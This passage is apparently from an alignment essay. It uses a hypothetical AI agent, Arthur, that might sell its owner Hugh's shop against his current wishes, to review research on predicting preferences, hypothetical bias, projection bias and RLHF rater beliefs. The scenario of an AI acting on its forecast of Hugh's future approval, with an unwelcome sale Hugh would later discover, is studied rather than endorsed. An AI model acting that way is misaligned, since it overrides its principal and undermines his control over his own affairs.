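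Success with opening hours wouldn't prove that Arthur can forecast life on the coast. The designers could train it on the smallest decisions and test it on somewhat larger ones, such as a month's closure for renovation, to see how fast its accuracy falls. For the largest decisions, they could use owners who sell up for their own reasons. Arthur would seal a forecast before each sale, and the owner would give a rating a year later. Because these owners wanted to sell and Hugh doesn't, accurate forecasts would be only weak evidence that Arthur can predict how Hugh would feel. Inaccurate forecasts would be stronger evidence against it, because if Arthur can't predict how people will feel about a move they chose, there is little reason to trust its forecast about one that Hugh would reject today.

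## Whether people can say what they would say

Hugh could make some of these forecasts himself. Before Arthur changes anything in the shop, the designers can ask Hugh how he would react to each plan, and Arthur can use his answers instead of guessing. Economists and psychologists have compared people's answers to such questions with how people act when the situation arises.

### Answering before the other player moves

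The closest laboratory match is the strategy method of experimental economics, which grew out of a 1967 proposal by Reinhard Selten. A participant states a response to every move another player could make, rather than waiting to see the move, and the experimenters carry out the response that fits the actual one. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) mentions a game with 66 pairs in which only five first players made the move that gave their partner a choice. Asking in advance produced 66 decisions instead of five. Arthur's designers have the same reason to ask about plans that will never happen.

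Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons between answers people gave in advance and answers they gave once they knew the other player's move. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results. In one trust game, players could pay a small fee to revise their advance answer after learning the real move. Only 12 of 80 did, and half of those became more generous and half less. Some of the others may have kept their answers because they disliked changing their minds.

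Punishment was an exception. In all five studies that measured punishment or the rejection of unfair offers, people punished more once the other player had really moved. If the method made no difference, five studies would all point that way only once in 32 times. These figures come from four of the five:

| Response | Stated in advance | After seeing the move |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unfavourable choice after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
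| Punishing an unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Punishing a selfish move when punishment is cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Rejecting an unequal split | 30% | 44% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 | 61% | 100% |

On this evidence, Hugh would underestimate how harshly he would treat Arthur after an unwelcome sale. But Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the opposite in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In an online experiment with 78 pairs, people who saw the real offer accepted it about 20 percentage points more often than people who answered in advance. In a laboratory study with 418 participants, the gap was 18 points after controlling for offer size. It rose to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject",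 though the statistical evidence for that increase is weak.

Chen and Schonger also report a 20-point gap across earlier ultimatum experiments, but their appendix makes that figure look less reliable. Only six of the 16 experiments with advance answers reported acceptance rates, and the gap falls to 10 points if larger experiments are given more weight.

A companion paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, gives a theoretical reason to expect differences. The two methods are equivalent if people care only about how the game actually ends. But someone may get some satisfaction from announcing that they would reject a mean offer, even if the offer never comes. Hugh might similarly enjoy saying that he would never forgive Arthur for selling.

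The largest test favours the strategy method. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment in which more than 8,000 participants played an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma, each with two possible moves. Asking people in advance didn't appear to change how often they rejected unfair offers or rewarded cooperation, but it made them less likely to reject fair offers or reward a player who hadn't cooperated, which the paper attributes to fewer mistakes.

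*Strategy vs. Direct Response Method* (Chen and Roel, 2019), the registered plan for an experiment of the same design, suggested two reasons advance answers might be wrong. People may fail to consider each possibility separately, so that someone who expects selfish treatment also responds coldly to a kind move. They may also use unlikely cases to look principled, because they don't expect to have to act on those answers. Both were conjectures, and neither problem seems to have had much effect on average in games this simple.

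So people can often say how they would respond to a simple move by someone else. The methods sometimes disagree about anger, but not consistently in one direction, so Arthur can't apply a standard correction to Hugh's answers. The games also involve small sums and last only a few minutes, which is too short for anyone's tastes to change.

### Money nobody has to pay

The participants in these experiments could win or lose real money by their answers. Surveys often ask what people would pay for something without collecting the money, and people then tend to name higher amounts than they pay when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both amounts. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of the hypothetical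 amount to the real one was 1.35, and a minority of comparisons had much higher ratios.

This error affects the present verdict. If Hugh knows that nothing will follow from his rating, he may approve a generous gift to his staff that he would refuse if Arthur were about to write the cheque. He has less reason to be careful with a rating that the designers collect only to train Arthur than with one that Arthur will act on. The figure of 1.35 concerns money, so we can't use it to estimate how far off his ratings would be.

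### Wanting tomorrow what one wants today

Another error, projection bias, affects Hugh's forecast of his later verdict. People expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin named this bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), which discusses an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungry, 78% of workers who were hungry while choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Both groups were choosing for the same time of day, so their present hunger should have made no difference.

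In the simplest version of their model, a person's forecast is a mixture:

forecast = (1 − α) × value by future tastes + α × value by present tastes

Here α runs from 0, for someone who forecasts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes that their tastes will never change. Suppose the gap between Hugh's 0.4 and 0.9 for the coast comes entirely from a change in his tastes. If α is 0.4, he will predict a rating of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 for his life there. If α is above 0.6, his forecast falls below the 0.6 he gives to keeping the shop and staying, and he will tell Arthur that he would regret the move.

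Hugh's rating of 0.4 can accurately report what he thinks today and still be influenced by projection bias. He may rate the move that low because he expects to go on missing his customers for years. Arthur could avoid the error by learning from how other shopkeepers felt after they had moved. If it learned from their predictions instead, it would learn their projection bias too.

The findings on punishment matter for forecasting something nearer, whether Hugh will decide to take back control of his affairs when he discovers the sale.

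### What a rater assumes will happen next

People who train AI systems already answer questions about plans they see only in part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, or short clips of an agent's behaviour, and training makes the agent do more of what they prefer. A clip often ends before it shows the consequences of the behaviour. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that raters then rely on their own beliefs about what the agent will do next.

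Their example is a car that can reach its destination by a quick route along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A rater who sees only the first part of each drive may prefer the cliff road, assuming the car will keep driving perfectly. But the rating is also used to train the car. If the trained car can't copy the drive exactly, or steers badly afterwards, it may go over the edge because the rater preferred that route.

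Researchers had previously modelled such comparisons in two main ways. Both give each clip a score, S, and assume that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−α(S₁ − S₂)))

where α now measures how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher score. In the older model, S is the total reward within the clip, so only what has happened so far counts. The "regret" model, which Knox and colleagues proposed, instead adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, assuming that the agent behaves perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues keep the second approach but replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the rater expects.

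A small decision problem shows how the three differ. A safe action leads to a reward of 0. A risky action earns nothing at first but leads to a point where the agent can gain or lose 10, depending on what it does next. Each clip shows only the first action.

- A rater who counts reward so far sees 0 in both clips and has no preference.
- A rater who assumes perfect play values the risky action at 10 and prefers it.
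- A rater who expects the agent to choose the losing move with probability q values the risky action at 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, and prefers it only if q is below one half.

If the trained agent will choose the losing move 70% of the time, the risky action is worth −4. The rater who assumed perfect play has then trained the agent to take an action that loses on average.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs about an agent's behaviour as those that lead raters to give the ratings that train the best agent possible from the clips they rate. This differs slightly from predicting the agent's behaviour as accurately as possible. With unlimited, error-free ratings and an agent that can learn any behaviour, raters can safely assume the agent will act perfectly. Real agents have limited data and make mistakes, so it may be better for raters to expect less.

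They also bound the damage from a mistaken belief. Suppose the rater's estimate of one action's value in one situation is off by δ. Under their assumptions, which include one-step clips, perfectly consistent raters and an agent that obeys every rating, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each later reward counts less. If γ is 0.9, an error of 0.05 can cost up to 0.5, because the agent may repeat the bad choice for as long as it runs. For several errors, they use the largest δ in the same formula. This seems to need a restriction. If a rater overrates one action by 0.6 and underrates another by 0.6 in the same situation, the agent can prefer an action that is almost 1.2 worse, so the loss could be nearly twice the stated bound.

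### Expectations on a grid and on the road

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters on a grid of 49 squares. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 200 for falling off a cliff, and gained 200 for reaching the goal. It sometimes moved at random, and the rater's assumption about how often this happened could be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average score.

| Rater assumes random moves in | Agent never moves randomly | Agent does so 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
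|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of steps | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best score in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that erred 10% of the time, where a rater who assumed it made no errors did better than one who knew its error rate. For the agent that erred most often, assuming a 10% error rate was worse than assuming no errors, although it was closer to the truth. The experiment supports the claim that expectations matter, but making them slightly more accurate didn't always help.

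To test whether real people's expectations influence their ratings, the researchers showed volunteers clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drives more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that saw no introductory video didn't differ reliably from either of the others. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The main analysis used 46 people from each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The crash video may have worked partly by making people think about accidents in general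 rather than by lowering their opinion of this car. Still, the study is direct evidence that a rater's answer can depend on something outside the clip.

Hugh faces the same difficulty when Arthur asks him to rate only the next step, as under MONA. Even though his present ratings of the four complete plans are fixed, his rating of a first step depends on how he expects Arthur to continue.

| What Hugh expects Arthur to do next year | Sell the shop | Keep the shop |
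|---|---|---|
| Whatever Hugh rates highest today | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Move him or leave him, with equal chances | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Move him to the coast regardless | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Hugh would keep the shop in the first case, have no preference in the second and sell it in the third, though he would have changed his mind only about Arthur.

Hugh may also not have a list of possible next steps in mind. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) argues that when people watch a robot, they compare its route with a few complete alternatives that would make sense for some goal, rather than going through every step it could have changed. When the researchers used this idea to choose which robot behaviour to show, viewers became better at predicting the robot in difficult cases but worse in easy ones. If Lee and colleagues are right,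 Hugh may hear "sell the shop" and picture a whole retirement, whether or not Arthur has one planned.

### Asking about invented behaviour

Showing people the behaviour they are judging leaves less to their imagination. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a user labels invented sequences of behaviour before the agent acts on what it has learned.

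The system first learns a model of how its surroundings respond to actions. It uses the model to invent sequences, and the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. The system learns from these labels to predict the user's judgement, then plans with those predictions. It asks about four kinds of sequence: those whose labels it is least certain about, those it predicts the user will like most, those it predicts the user will like least, and those least like anything already labelled. If the system has wrongly learned that some behaviour is excellent, the second kind lets the user correct the mistake before the system acts on it.

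Invented behaviour can become too strange to judge, so the system picks the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question would be and p how likely the sequence is under the learned model. A larger λ makes the questions more realistic.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with systems that could ask only about behaviour they had carried out in the training environment, where they either followed their current estimate of what the user wanted or acted at random. The three tasks were recognising handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training in a setting that contained only 5 to 9, crossing a small map to a goal without entering a trap, and playing a car-racing game from images.

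The clearest result came from the map task, where the agent started far from the trap in training and near it in the test. ReQueST could request labels for any position, so it learned to recognise every unsafe one without entering any of them while it collected labels, and its agent never fell into the trap. The other systems didn't learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better on the other two tasks. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and map systems under training conditions, asking about real behaviour worked at least as well.

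The best degree of realism in the questions varied by task. On the map, the questions couldn't be limited to positions the system could reach in a single step. In the racing game, loosely constrained questions produced incomprehensible images, and keeping to situations that were feasible according to the model worked best. A designer who wants to ask Hugh about extreme plans would face the same trade-off.

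The users in all these experiments were programs that knew the right labels. ReQueST therefore showed that answers about invented behaviour are useful to an AI, but not whether people can give them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Human contractors supplied all the data for an agent that collected objects in a three-dimensional world, and it behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent with standard training. Later, RLHS used language models to simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice.

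Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge behaviour that involves very long-term decisions, such as running a transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Hugh's move is another decision of this kind.

### Putting the question to Hugh

Someone who asks Hugh "How would you rate it if Arthur sold the shop?" leaves him to assume at least three things, and the evidence on raters suggests that his answer will depend on what he assumes. He needs to know the later steps, including what Arthur will do if Hugh objects. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behaviour, so Hugh should also hear how often Arthur's plans go wrong.

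The question has to make clear whether Arthur should give his opinion today or predict his later one, or his rating may mix the two. Asking for them separately confines projection bias to the prediction, which Arthur can compare with the experience of people who have moved.

The question also has to specify what Hugh is supposed to know. He could judge with only the facts he has now, or as if he had learned that the shop is thriving, what the buyer will pay and why Arthur wants to sell. If he were told to imagine that he already knows what living by the sea is like, he would still have to predict it, and his rating would depend on that prediction without showing it.

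A fuller version might read: "The shop is doing well. Arthur would sell it in March for the price shown here, and would move you to the coast next spring unless you objected. Knowing only this, how do you rate the plan today?" This is already longer than the short prompts Armstrong wanted.
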